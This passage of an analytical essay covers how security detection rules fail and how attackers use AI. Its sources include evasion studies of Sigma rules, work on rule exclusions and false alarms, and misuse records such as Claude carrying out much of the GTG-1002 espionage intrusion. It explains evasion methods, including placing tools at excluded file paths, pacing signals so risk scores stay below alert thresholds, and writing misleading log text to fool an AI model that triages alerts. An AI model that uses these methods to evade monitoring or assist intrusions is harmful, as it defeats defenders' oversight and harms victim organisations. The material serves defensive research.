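The fall from 69.9 to 22.7 percent is to be expected from a detector that looks for similar text. The de-obfuscators failed for a related reason, since a command that uses another program has no obfuscation for them to remove.

SPECTRA also outperformed five general-purpose language models on the researchers' measures, which suggests that in early 2026 an attacker could do better with a specialized tool than by just asking a chatbot to rewrite a command. The models didn't necessarily do badly, though, since the earlier method had already evaded more than a third of the rules. The result is also weak evidence about an AI operator, which could run a tool like SPECTRA or check its own commands against the public Sigma rules before using them.

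### What a rule is called and what it matches

These results show the difference between what a rule is supposed to detect and what its conditions check, which the word "behavior" tends to blur. Suppose a company wants to know when anyone changes a server's clock. One analyst writes a rule that fires when a program called settime.exe runs. Another writes one that fires when the operating system records a clock change. Both title their rule "Clock changed" and label it with the same technique.

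Both rules fire if an employee uses settime.exe, but only the second fires if the employee uses a script or the settings window. The first rule is labeled as detecting a clock change, but it detects a program that people often use to make one. The second rule detects the change itself, as labeled, but it also fires whenever the server corrects its own clock automatically, so the analyst needs a way to separate those events from the rest.

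The Sigma rules in these tests were mostly of the first kind. Their labels come from the top of the pyramid, but a rule's actual level depends on the smallest change that evades it. A rule that can be evaded by rewording a command is matching an artifact, while one that forces the attacker to use a different program is at the level of tools. At least 38 percent of the rules Uetz and colleagues tested were no higher than artifacts. SPECTRA's results imply that at most 27 percent of the rules it faced could be at the top, and some of those may have held only because SPECTRA didn't find a variant that evades them.

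All process-creation rules also have a weakness that neither experiment measured. They can match only when a new program starts, so they miss an attacker who does the same work inside a program that is already running.

This doesn't make the rules bad. Someone who wrote a rule for downloads with one particular program may have intended it to be that narrow, and the rule may catch many careless intruders. But an organization that measures its coverage by counting labels would overrate such rules, and would have counted the 12 broken ones too.

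### From one rule to a whole attack

Uetz and colleagues and the SPECTRA team measured evasion one rule at a time, but an intruder has to get past all the rules. Even in the hand test, a command that evaded the rule under study could have set off another rule that had also matched the original command. Later steps of the attack, such as moving to another computer, would give the defender more chances to detect it, though an attacker who knows the rules can choose steps covered by the weakest ones.

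The security blog lolcads (2025) simulated a complete attack sequence that forges a Kerberos "golden ticket", a login credential that lets an intruder pose as any user on a Windows network. The test used tools that MITRE's Center had collected to imitate the Russian group APT29. Undisguised, the attack set off 1,564 alerts from 27 Sigma rules. After five kinds of change to disguise it, the attack set off 10 alerts from 5 rules.

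The paper reports a 99.99 percent reduction in alerts, but its own counts give 99.4 percent. Either figure exaggerates the damage, because two noisy rules produced 1,392 of the alerts and one very simple change silenced both rules. In total, the changes silenced 22 of the 27 rules, or 81 percent.

Most of the alerts that survived came from opening remote sessions on other machines, which the attack couldn't do without, even though no one had set out to write invariant rules for this test. Others came from scripts inside Windows that the writers couldn't alter.

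A defender who noticed any of those ten alerts could still have caught the intrusion. Administrators also open remote sessions, though, and the blog doesn't report how often the five surviving rules fire on a normal day. The writers turned off nearly every other security measure to test only the rules, so a real network would probably have put more obstacles in the way. The test also covered only one attack on one small network.

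### The missing price

None of these experiments measured how much effort the changes take, which is what the pyramid ranks. Uetz and colleagues describe their evasions as straightforward, and lolcads arranges its changes by the work involved, but neither reports how many hours the changes take. SPECTRA shows that a program can do the rewriting, which suggests that rewriting each command takes little effort once the program exists, but it doesn't show how much effort an attacker would need for a whole intrusion.

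Uetz and colleagues and the lolcads writers could also run a command, see which rules fired, and try again as often as they liked. Attackers can do this only with rules they can obtain. For private rules, the tests therefore show how many gaps an attacker could hit by chance, not how easily an attacker could find them on purpose. The Sigma snapshot also dates from 2021, and the collection has grown more than fourfold since. The tests don't address whether defenders can use machines to rewrite their rules as fast as attackers rewrite commands.

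### Testing a rule on an invariant

SPECTRA's variants mostly test whether a rule still works when the attack uses a different program. A rule that targets an invariant should still work by definition, so an experiment would test whether an expert was right to call the trace an invariant. The tester would need to define the technique's boundaries in advance. Otherwise, the rule's author could dismiss any evasion by saying the attacker had switched to a different technique.

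The people writing the attacks should also work independently of the people writing the rules, and the test machines should record everything the rules might use, including commands, registry changes and network traffic. The same rules would have to run on ordinary activity from a real organization to measure false alarms, because a rule that fires on everything would also catch every rewritten attack. Testers would have to record how long each evasion took, for both human attackers and AI operators.

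No published experiment seems to do all of this. The closest is a test of rules for attacks on known software flaws. In *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026) built Encore, which turns a public proof-of-concept exploit (a program that demonstrates an attack on a flaw) into detection rules. They tested it on 45 flaws, 41 of them in web applications or web-facing equipment, by running the rules on logs from attacks that used different code. Splunk had recorded the logs for 33 of the flaws, and the researchers never saw the code behind those attacks. They recorded the logs for the other 12 themselves, using another author's exploit for each web flaw.

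Encore's rules found attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws, while Splunk's published rules for the same flaws found attacks on 32. The main reason is that exploits for the same flaw have to target the same place. Independent exploits for a web flaw must send their requests to the same vulnerable page, so the page's address is nearly constant even when the rest of the attack differs.

But legitimate users may visit the same page. For 31 of the 43 flaws, Encore could match only the request to the vulnerable page or its surroundings, and Shoaib and colleagues treat such a match as a lead for an analyst to check. On three applications, these rules flagged 27 of 736 harmless requests, and Splunk's rules flagged the same 27. The rules for the other 12 flaws matched the content of the attack or what it did on the server, and they raised no alarms on 27,081 harmless requests.

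The researchers also tried the crude alternative of turning every fixed piece of text in an exploit into a rule. These rules found attacks on 34 flaws but flagged 676 legitimate requests, because exploits contain a lot of text that also appears in normal traffic, such as the name of a web browser.

Encore's results are encouraging for rules that target invariants, but flaws in web applications are an easy case because an attacker can't move the vulnerable page. Attackers have more ways to carry out a technique such as stealing credentials. The people who wrote the exploits in those logs also had no reason to avoid Encore's rules, whereas SPECTRA generates its commands to get past a rule.

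## Rule histories: false alarms and the exceptions they leave behind

The main practical objection to behavior rules is that legitimate users and software do many of the same things as attackers. The 27 harmless requests that Encore's rules flagged are a small example.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centers (the teams that handle an organization's alerts) and interviewed 21. The practitioners attributed most so-called false positives to benign triggers, which are correct matches on the organization's legitimate activity. Correcting the rule can't remove these alerts, because the rule already matches what its author intended.

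### Why rare attacks make alerts unreliable

Attacks are also rare, so even an accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed this with Bayes' theorem. If I is an intrusion and A is an alert, the probability that an alert is real is:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

Suppose an organization logs 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A rule matches 90 percent of the malicious events and 0.001 percent of the harmless ones. It produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 1 alert in 12 is real.

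| Case | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| The rule matches every malicious event | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| The rule matches a tenth as many harmless events | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Attackers cause ten times as many malicious events | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Improving detection barely helps compared with reducing the false-alarm rate. This is a problem for rules at the top of the pyramid, which catch more versions of an attack but also match more legitimate activity. A hash rule that caught only two of the ten malicious events but raised no false alarms would produce two alerts, both worth reading.

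The last row shows that if cheap AI attacks increase the number of malicious events while ordinary activity stays the same, a larger share of alerts will be real. Axelsson expected this share to fall, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions.

Axelsson's example was a small office with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, the system could falsely flag only 1 record in 100,000, even if it caught every intrusion. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2 percent of alarms would be real. He assumed that people stop trusting a system when half its alarms are false, and called even that generous. He based this on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because nobody had tested it on intrusion alerts.

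### One center's alerts

An analyst could probably tolerate 100 false alerts a day from one rule. But 200 such rules would produce 20,000 a day if they all matched different events, and real organizations do see that many.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed 115.6 million alerts from the network monitor at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. The monitor raised about 135,000 alerts a day from April 2018 to August 2020. From December 2020 to July 2022, after the center had improved its rules, the monitor raised about 25,000 a day. A router handled 45 percent of these automatically, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a security team of nine.

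The researchers classified alerts by cause only for the second period. Successful attacks caused 0.01 percent of them, failed attempts 27 percent and benign triggers 49 percent. The researchers couldn't determine the cause of the remaining 24 percent. If AI makes attacks cheaper, many of the additional alerts may come from failed attempts, which also take time to sort.

The 0.01 percent is 1,114 alerts from three attacks, and 1,101 of those came from one attack. In that attack, an intruder got into a database server through an account with no password and used the server to scan other networks. The first alert came two minutes after the break-in, at 3:44 in the morning, but an analyst didn't block the server until 7:11. Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 set off no relevant network alert.

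These figures are weaker evidence about behavior rules than they first appear. More than a third of the benign triggers were notices that logging had failed, and another 38 percent came from outside companies the center had hired to test its security. Only the second group resembles legitimate users acting like attackers. The data also exclude EDR alerts, and unlike most companies, the center lets researchers connect from anywhere in the world.

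### How rules change

A maintainer who gets complaints about a noisy rule could rewrite it, lower its severity or delete it. Adding an exclusion is usually easier and keeps the rest of the rule working. On 28 November 2021, for example, a maintainer added one line to Sigma's rule for programs that access LSASS memory. The rule has since ignored the path of taskhostw.exe, a Windows program that had been causing false alarms.

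Public collections keep every version of their rules, so researchers can count such decisions. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, reconstructed the histories of 6,859 rules from Sigma and Splunk's public collection, up to April 2026. They converted each version into a tree of conditions so that reordering or reformatting a rule wouldn't count as a change. In each collection, the logic of about 56 percent of rules had changed at least once, and the median number of changes among those rules was two.

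Long and Evans then had the AI model GPT-5 compare each pair of versions and classify the change. In Sigma, 41.3 percent of changes made a rule match more, 30.2 percent reduced false alarms and 12 percent did both. The model couldn't classify the rest. So maintainers widened rules more often than they narrowed them, which is evidence against the idea that rules only get weaker.

About 30 percent of the Sigma rules that had ever changed were widened at some point and narrowed at another. One Splunk rule detects new administrator accounts from two events, the creation of an account and its addition to the administrators' group. Its maintainers kept switching between a version that could fire on either event and one that required both. Long and Evans suggest that the maintainers had no feedback from real deployments to help them choose.

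Fixes for false alarms also came closer together. Among Sigma rules, the median gap between these fixes was 32 days, compared with 125 days between changes that widened a rule. Long and Evans checked GPT-5's answers for consistency and against their own comparison of the conditions, but neither check shows what a maintainer intended.

### Counting exclusions

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, used the Sigma part of the same data, which covers 8,234 changes over nine years. Let E be the number of exclusion conditions in a rule, V the number of values listed inside them, and S the number of conditions that determine what the rule matches. The researchers counted a change as an added exclusion if it met this test:

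(ΔE > 0, or ΔE = 0 and ΔV > 0) and ΔS ≤ 0

The last part leaves out changes that make a rule match something new and add an exclusion to limit false alarms from the new part. V matters because 31 percent of the added exclusions only lengthened an existing list, as in the LSASS example, and a comparison of the rules' structure would miss these.

Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, or 5.4 additions for each withdrawal. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 excluded more at the end of the period than at the start, and 37 excluded less. In April 2026, though, only about one in five rules in the main Sigma collection had any exclusions.

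These results don't contradict Long and Evans. A maintainer can widen a rule to detect another program without removing an exclusion for a different one, so the same rule can gain both detections and exclusions each year.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimated that 89.9 percent of exclusions stay in place for at least a year and 86.7 percent for at least three. They used the Kaplan-Meier method, which accounts for exclusions too recent to have been observed for three years. Sigma's maintainers do remove required conditions. In Long and Evans' data, changes that removed them were about as common as changes that added them, although many of those changes only rewrote a rule.

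Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because analysts review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would prompt a review. Just over half of the removals happened within six months, which fits this explanation, but they didn't test it. A lasting exclusion may also be correct, since an organization that still uses the backup program still needs the exclusion.

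### How far to trust the count

The first author labeled 120 changes by hand without seeing the maintainers' comments. Of the 58 detected exclusions that he could judge, 48 were real, a precision of 0.828. He couldn't judge 27 of the 120 changes, because it is often hard to tell from a rule's text alone whether a change narrows the rule. The maintainers' comments also support the method. Words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in 30.9 percent of the comments on added exclusions and in 3 percent of the comments on changes that neither added nor withdrew an exclusion.

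The recall of 0.911 is much less certain. The researchers estimated how many exclusions the test missed by checking samples of the changes it had rejected. The largest group had 5,861 changes, and the estimate for it comes from 13 sampled changes that could be judged, none of which was a missed exclusion. If 5 percent of that group were missed exclusions, recall would be about 0.76, and a sample of 13 would still contain none about half the time.

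The researchers list several kinds of narrowing that their test misses. For example, replacing two named programs with an entire folder makes a rule ignore more, but the test records it as a withdrawal. They conclude that the true ratio is higher than 5.4.

The test can also err in the other direction, because it counts values in exclusion lists but not in the lists of what a rule matches. A change that lengthens both lists therefore counts as an added exclusion. Long and Evans describe a rule that detects renamed copies of sensitive Windows programs by comparing the name stored inside a file with the file's current name. When its maintainers added a newer version of PowerShell, they put its internal name on the list to detect and its normal file name on the list to ignore. By the definition above, that is an added exclusion, even though the rule now detects more. Such cases are probably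 among the 17 percent of detections that the author rejected.

### What exclusions cost a robust rule

Under the scoring method of MITRE's Center, an exclusion can lower a rule's robustness to that of the exclusion itself. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured how easily an attacker could match the 5,336 values in exclusions that involve file paths. A program without administrator rights could match 64.1 percent of them with the right file name or location. Matching another 33 percent would require permission to write to a protected folder.

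If a rule excludes any path ending in \Windows\System32\csrss.exe, an intruder can evade it without access to the real system folder. They can create folders with the same names inside a user's own directory and put a program named csrss.exe there.

The 64.1 percent figure overstates the danger in one way, because it treats each value separately. An exclusion can require several values at once, such as a certain file name and a certain parent folder, and the attacker would have to match all of them. The 33 percent figure may understate the danger, because reading LSASS memory normally requires administrator rights, and an intruder with those rights can already write to most protected folders.

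The LSASS rule targets an invariant, but by the end of November 2021 it had seven groups of exclusions. An intruder who runs a tool from an excluded path can do what the rule was written to detect without triggering it. On MITRE's levels, the access condition would score near the top, but a file-name exclusion would score 1, which would bring the complete rule down to 1.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran didn't score the rules' robustness, so their data don't show how many strong rules have been weakened in this way. In Uetz and colleagues' tests, many Sigma rules failed when the attacker only reworded a command. An exclusion does little further harm to a rule that is already so easy to evade. Exclusions do the most damage to rules that are otherwise hard to evade, and such rules probably also match the most legitimate activity and so need the most exclusions.

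A weakened rule matters less if another rule covers the same technique. The Sigma rules in the study covered 329 ATT&CK techniques, 84 of which had only one rule. That count seems to include only rules whose logic had changed at least once, so an unchanged rule may also cover some of the 84. The count is also based on the rules' own labels and doesn't include coverage from other products an organization runs.

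Maintainers don't seem to take more care with those single rules. Of 71 exclusions on them, 63 (89 percent) were still in place, compared with 86 percent of exclusions on rules with a backup. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 71 exclusions in one group, the test could have missed a moderate one.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend starting a review with the 657 path values that are both broad and open to any program. They also recommend giving exclusions an expiry date and warning maintainers when a rule is the only one for its technique. Maintainers can also tighten exclusions, as one did by replacing five that used bare file names with three that gave full paths. The researchers couldn't tell which exclusions were mistakes, because that depends on what software each organization runs.

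### Combining weak signals

Defenders can also reduce false alarms without adding exclusions by using loose correlation, which requires several suspicious signs before an alert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two signs appears by chance on 1 percent of an organization's 10,000 computers each day. A rule that looks for only one of the signs would raise 100 false alarms a day. If the signs are independent, a rule that requires both would raise about one. If an attack leaves each sign 90 percent of the time, the combined rule would catch 81 percent of attacks. But the signs often aren't independent, since an administrator who repairs a server may produce both.

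Yang and colleagues found some support for this in the supercomputing center's data. They scored each computer daily, giving higher scores to those that set off unusual combinations of alerts. All three attacks from the second period had exceptionally high scores, but this was a very small test, and the researchers already knew about the attacks.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared ways of combining signals in a simulated company based on what Google has published about its systems. The simulation had 200 employees, 415,040 logged events a day, 26 types of attack, and legitimate activity that resembled the attacks. Each method learned from the first 12 hours, which didn't count toward the results.

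| Method | False alarms a day | Attacks found | Attacks found if analysts accept 10 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns matched to single events | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Rules that also check context, such as who is on call, and count events over time | 4,310 | 69% | 0% |
| The same rules with learned exceptions | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Learned exceptions and combined signals | 11 | 63% | 63% |
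| The same, also sharing suspicion between linked people, devices and services | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Context made little difference by itself. The exceptions removed nearly all the false alarms but lowered detection by nine percentage points. Canale had written 16 of the attack types before tuning the rules and 10 afterwards, and the tuned rules found only a third as many of the later ones. This suggests that tests on known attacks understate how much detection exclusions lose in general, and an AI operator that tries unfamiliar routes may run into more of the gaps they leave.

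Combining signals can replace some exclusions. Canale recommends giving each signal a weight w = s / (1 + f/10), where s is the signal's score and f is the number of times its rule fires per day, so a noisy rule counts for less but isn't ignored. Each new signal raises the risk r for a person or device to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), and the system alerts when the risk reaches 0.7 and at least two signals support it.

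A signal that scores 0.8, from a rule that fires ten times a day, has a weight of 0.4. Three of these in quick succession raise the risk to 0.4, then 0.64, then 0.78, which triggers an alert. But the risk halves every six hours, so if an intruder leaves only one such signal every six hours, it never exceeds about 0.57, which is too low to trigger an alert. Waiting is almost no burden for an AI operator, although a slower intrusion gives defenders more time to notice other evidence.

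Computing cost less than $0.0003 per million events, so the limit was analysts' time. When the simulated company grew tenfold but analysts would accept no more false alarms than before, the share of attacks they found fell by half.

Canale also tried having a language model close alerts it classified as harmless. The model removed 90 percent of the false alarms it processed, but also dismissed 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. Attackers could make this worse by writing innocent explanations into the log fields they control. A complete system that sent the riskiest alerts to analysts without running them through the model found 61 percent of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. It found 17 percent of attacks of the types Canale held back from tuning.

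These results come from one author's simulation, in which every system keeps complete logs and the records link each person to the right devices and accounts. Canale calls the positive results best cases. On a real record of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which includes known red-team intrusions, the methods found the red team only once within the limit of ten false alarms a day. That record came from a single source and had no tables linking people to devices, so the methods had little to combine.

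## Misuse records: what attackers do with AI

How much AI strains detection rules depends on what attackers use it for. The companies that run AI models have the most direct evidence, because they can read the requests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarized what each account had done and matched the techniques to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

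### What attackers asked for

The most common tactic was Defense Evasion, or avoiding detection, which 84 percent of the accounts used AI for. The most common technique, at 69 percent, was developing capabilities, mostly writing malware. The table shows how the main uses affect a defender's rules.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts | Effect on detection rules |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% | Gives the attacker new tools and new hashes |
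| Disguising files or code | 65% | Defeats rules that match a known file or text inside it |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 56% | None by itself |
| Disabling or getting around security software | 55% | Can remove the records that rules depend on |
| Inserting code into a running program | 30% | Avoids rules that need to see a new program start |
| Lateral movement (going from one computer to others in the network) | 6.5% | None by itself |

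Most of this help concerns the lower and middle levels of the pyramid. An attacker who gets a new disguise for each file doesn't need to change their methods. But disabling security software and inserting code into running programs can also defeat rules that target behavior.

Attackers used AI much less once they were inside a network. Lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, getting data out and causing damage together made up 8.7 percent of the observations. The mix changed only a little during the year. Requests about finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent from the first half to the second, while requests about developing capabilities fell by 12 percent.

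The number of techniques per account is also a poor indicator of skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled account holders used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This fits the idea that AI spares attackers much of the learning that Bianco counted on to make behavior hard to change. The evidence is weak, though, because asking a model about a technique is much easier than using it successfully against a defended network.

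### How Anthropic scored the risk

Each account got a score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

Threat covers the account holder's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Vulnerability here means how much the model could enable the harm. Access through coding agents or other programs scores higher than ordinary chat. Impact covers the actual or possible consequences.

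Traditional risk formulas multiply such parts, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them together instead, so that an account that had built working malware would stand out even with no known victim. They acknowledge that the sum therefore doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the latest edition of its breach report, analyzed 793 accounts from the same Anthropic data, which at that point ended a month earlier. Fewer than 1 percent of those accounts, at most seven, were rated high or critical, so nearly all of the increase must have been movement from low to medium.

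A small shift in scores can also cause a large change in the share above a cutoff. If the scores in both halves followed bell curves with the same spread, an average rise of about 0.6 standard deviations would produce the whole change.

Guru and colleagues say the growth was concentrated among accounts that used AI for the most harmful work, such as lateral movement and stealing credentials, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Lateral movement can't explain much of the growth, because only 54 accounts used AI for it in the whole year, while the rise amounts to about 94 accounts if each half of the year had 416.

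The score also depends on Anthropic's own tools. Claude graded each account holder's skill from their prompts, and Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful requests, supplied part of the impact score. A change to those classifiers halfway through the year could have raised scores even if the attackers hadn't changed. Leaving out the skill grade hardly changed the ranking of accounts (rank correlation 0.96). This rules out one source of error but doesn't show that the rest of the score measures danger correctly.

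The same problem affects the finding that lateral movement was the best marker of a high-risk account. Accounts that used AI for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that gap may be built into the scoring, because a safety classifier should react to a request to break into a second computer.

### The attacker that technique counts missed

Guru and colleagues report only one attacker with the maximum risk score of 100, GTG-1002. This is Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign, disclosed by the company in November 2025, in which Claude carried out much of the intrusion. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about twice the median, across 13 tactics. But dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and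 the score was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains only about 7 percent of the variation in scores.

Guru and colleagues argue that orchestration set GTG-1002 apart. The group had built software around the model that let it chain the steps of an attack together and decide what to do next. All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in version 18 of ATT&CK, the version the researchers used, but it had no identifier for orchestration, the feature they considered most dangerous. They want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing tactics, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

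It's a reasonable guess that orchestration distinguishes dangerous attackers in general, but one attacker is thin evidence for it. MITRE's catalogs do cover some uses of AI. ATT&CK has an entry for obtaining AI as a capability, and ATLAS, a separate MITRE catalog about AI systems, has one called "Deploy AI Agent". Google has used the ATLAS entry to label malware that runs an AI agent's loop on the victim's phone, whereas GTG-1002's agent ran on a machine the attackers controlled.

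The lack of an ATT&CK identifier for orchestration matters more for counting attacks than for writing detection rules. An ATT&CK technique usually describes an action whose traces a defender can look for, whereas orchestration is about who or what chooses the next step. A victim's logs show the logins and commands, perhaps in very quick succession, and a rule that detects reading LSASS memory matches whether a person or a model chose to read it. Anthropic is better placed to detect orchestration because it can see the prompts and the model's tool use, and it is developing ways to detect autonomous attacks from them. A new ATT&CK identifier would help defenders write rules only if someone could list traces of orchestration that a victim can log.

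### How rare the techniques were

AI could also hurt defenders by making obscure techniques easy. Verizon tested this with MITRE's list of known malicious programs and hacking tools, which records the techniques each one uses. For each observation in the Anthropic data, Verizon counted the listed programs that already used the same technique, and considered a technique rarer if fewer programs used it.

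The median of the 9,897 observations involved a technique used by 55 known programs. Less than 2.5 percent involved a technique used by one known program or none. These included tampering with the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Verizon concluded that attackers mainly use AI to automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

A well-known technique may still lack a good detection rule. The three commercial vendors that Virkud and colleagues studied had rules for only about half of ATT&CK's techniques, and Uetz and colleagues evaded many Sigma rules by rewording a command. The measure also counts requests, so if hundreds of people ask for help with the same common disguise, they pull the median toward well-known techniques. Verizon notes that "rare" here means uncommon within ATT&CK. A technique missing from the catalog could not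 appear in the data.

A new attack can also use a technique that is already catalogued. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about) that Google believes criminals developed with AI. It let someone with a valid password skip the second login check on a popular tool for administering servers. Google classified this under ATT&CK's entry for developing exploits, which also covers exploits for flaws that have been public for years. A defender whose rules each target a known flaw would have had no rule for this exploit.

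Verizon warned that its assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published". The Anthropic data ended in February 2026, and Verizon said in its press release that the report's data predated the latest advances in frontier models.

### Malware that AI wrote

Google reports that groups linked to Russia attacked Ukrainian organizations with two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which contain a lot of harmless code that a language model wrote as camouflage. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, only to look like an ordinary administrative script. CANFAIL contains comments identifying which blocks of code are never used. The zero-day exploit also had signs that a language model wrote it, including tutorial-style notes and a made-up severity score for the flaw.

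These signs help analysts work out that a model wrote the code, but they make poor indicators because an attacker can delete the comments or ask the model not to write them. The camouflage changes how a file looks to a scanner that reads it, but the malicious part still does the same things when it runs, so a rule for that behavior would be unaffected.

AI has also shortened the time it takes to build a tool from scratch. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) notes that Verizon's timeline of the year includes VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days. Kabra and colleagues estimated that replacing a tool takes weeks.

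### Malware that asks a model for code

Some malware contacts an AI model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first such families it had seen, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, in November 2025 and called the approach nascent. Mynavi News' *AIを悪用するマルウェア登場、オンデマンドでコード生成* (2025) describes both. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes HONESTCUE, from Google's February 2026 report, and Google's May report covers PROMPTSPY. The security company SentinelOne reported a fifth, MalTerminal, but The Hacker News (2025) says there is no evidence that anyone deployed it.

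| Malware | What it asks the model for | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Disguised versions of its own script | Still in development or testing |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands to run on the victim's computer | APT28, against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and runs more malware | No known campaign |
| PROMPTSPY | Where to tap on an Android phone's screen | Google disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets, and found no infected apps in its store |
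| MalTerminal | Ransomware, or code that gives the attacker remote control | None |

Only one of the five has a confirmed target in these reports, so this kind of malware is still mostly experimental in the field. But the method does remove traces that hash rules need. HONESTCUE compiles the code the model generates and runs the next piece of malware in memory, so no file reaches the disk.

PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, sends a description of everything on the phone's screen to a Gemini model, which replies with the next action and where on the screen to perform it. The attacker can replace the control server and access keys while the malware is running, but the malware still has to read the screen through Android's accessibility functions and imitate a person's taps. A rule that detects this behavior wouldn't depend on the model's output, but it would also match some apps that help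 disabled people use their phones.

### Prompts and access keys

Malware that uses a commercial AI model needs an access key, a string of characters that identifies the customer. The malware usually carries this key and the prompts it will send, which gives defenders a new trace to look for.

SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes how its research team, SentinelLABS, searched a year of files on VirusTotal for API keys and prompts. A provider's keys share a recognizable structure, so one rule can match keys that nobody has seen before. The search found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of these were harmless files that contained a leaked key. A key alone is therefore a poor sign of malware. The team also searched for prompts inside programs and had a language model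 judge whether they looked malicious, which is how they discovered MalTerminal.

An access key resembles an artifact, but losing it can hurt the attacker more. If the provider cancels the key, every copy of the malware that relies on it stops getting answers at once, on every victim's network. This works even if no defender has received the key as an indicator, which matters because threat feeds overlap so little.

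Neither trace is an invariant, though. PROMPTSPY can receive new keys from its control server. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers using software that automatically registers accounts with AI companies, and relay services that pool many accounts behind one address. Some attackers steal access instead. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Mandiant responded to several cases in 2026 in which intruders ran up charges on a victim's AI account, sometimes more than $100,000 in a day.

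Attackers can also avoid commercial AI providers. PromptLock, a research prototype, uses gpt-oss:20b, which anyone can download and run. According to SonicWall, PromptLock's prompts are still written into the program, but a control server could send them one at a time instead.

The attacker must somehow get the model's answers to the infected computer, so a defender could look for unfamiliar programs that contact an AI service. Such contact would once have been rare, but Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) found that 45 percent of employees now use AI regularly on company devices, up from 15 percent a year earlier. The rule would need to exclude approved software, and an attacker could get around a list of AI companies' addresses by using a relay.

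Searching for keys and prompts also misses most of the misuse in Anthropic's records. A program that a model has already written doesn't need a key to run, and an agent on the attacker's own machine keeps its key there.

### The latest cases

Google's reports from the autumn of 2026 describe attackers who gave AI agents more of the work. In the second quarter, Mandiant investigated an intruder who had broken into an organization's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of other organizations' and people's credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that AI planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed their own errors and switched between IP addresses without help. The addresses looked legitimate because the traffic came from the victim's cloud systems. Defenders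 would have needed a lot of time and effort to block addresses that the attacker could change with almost none.

In that September report, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. By November it had found one that came close, called exploit_agent, on a server the attacker had left exposed. When a popular web application gets a patch, exploit_agent compares the code before and after, looks for the flaw the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. The victims seem to have been mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education.

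Other attackers use ready-made agents. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source system intended for authorized security testing, since at least August. Their targets included banks, hospitals and government bodies.

The November report on balance supports Verizon's finding, though Verizon's data was nine months old by then. Google said that intrusions still relied on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, but that their speed and scale had changed. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said much the same in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. So in these records AI makes files, addresses, artifacts and tools easier to replace, while the techniques mostly stay familiar.

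Google also found that the agent systems "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in their traffic and code that make them easier to catch, which helps defenders in the short term. But many of those traces belong to particular systems, so a rule that matches them detects a tool rather than attacker behavior. Help Net Security reports that some attackers are already building their own systems, and that Google expects the activity to become stealthier as the tools improve.

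Defenders who build rules from public exploits, as Encore does, also have to deal with some that don't work. After patches for two PHP flaws came out in October, hundreds of exploits that didn't work appeared online, and the security community had to check each one.

### Who is missing from the records

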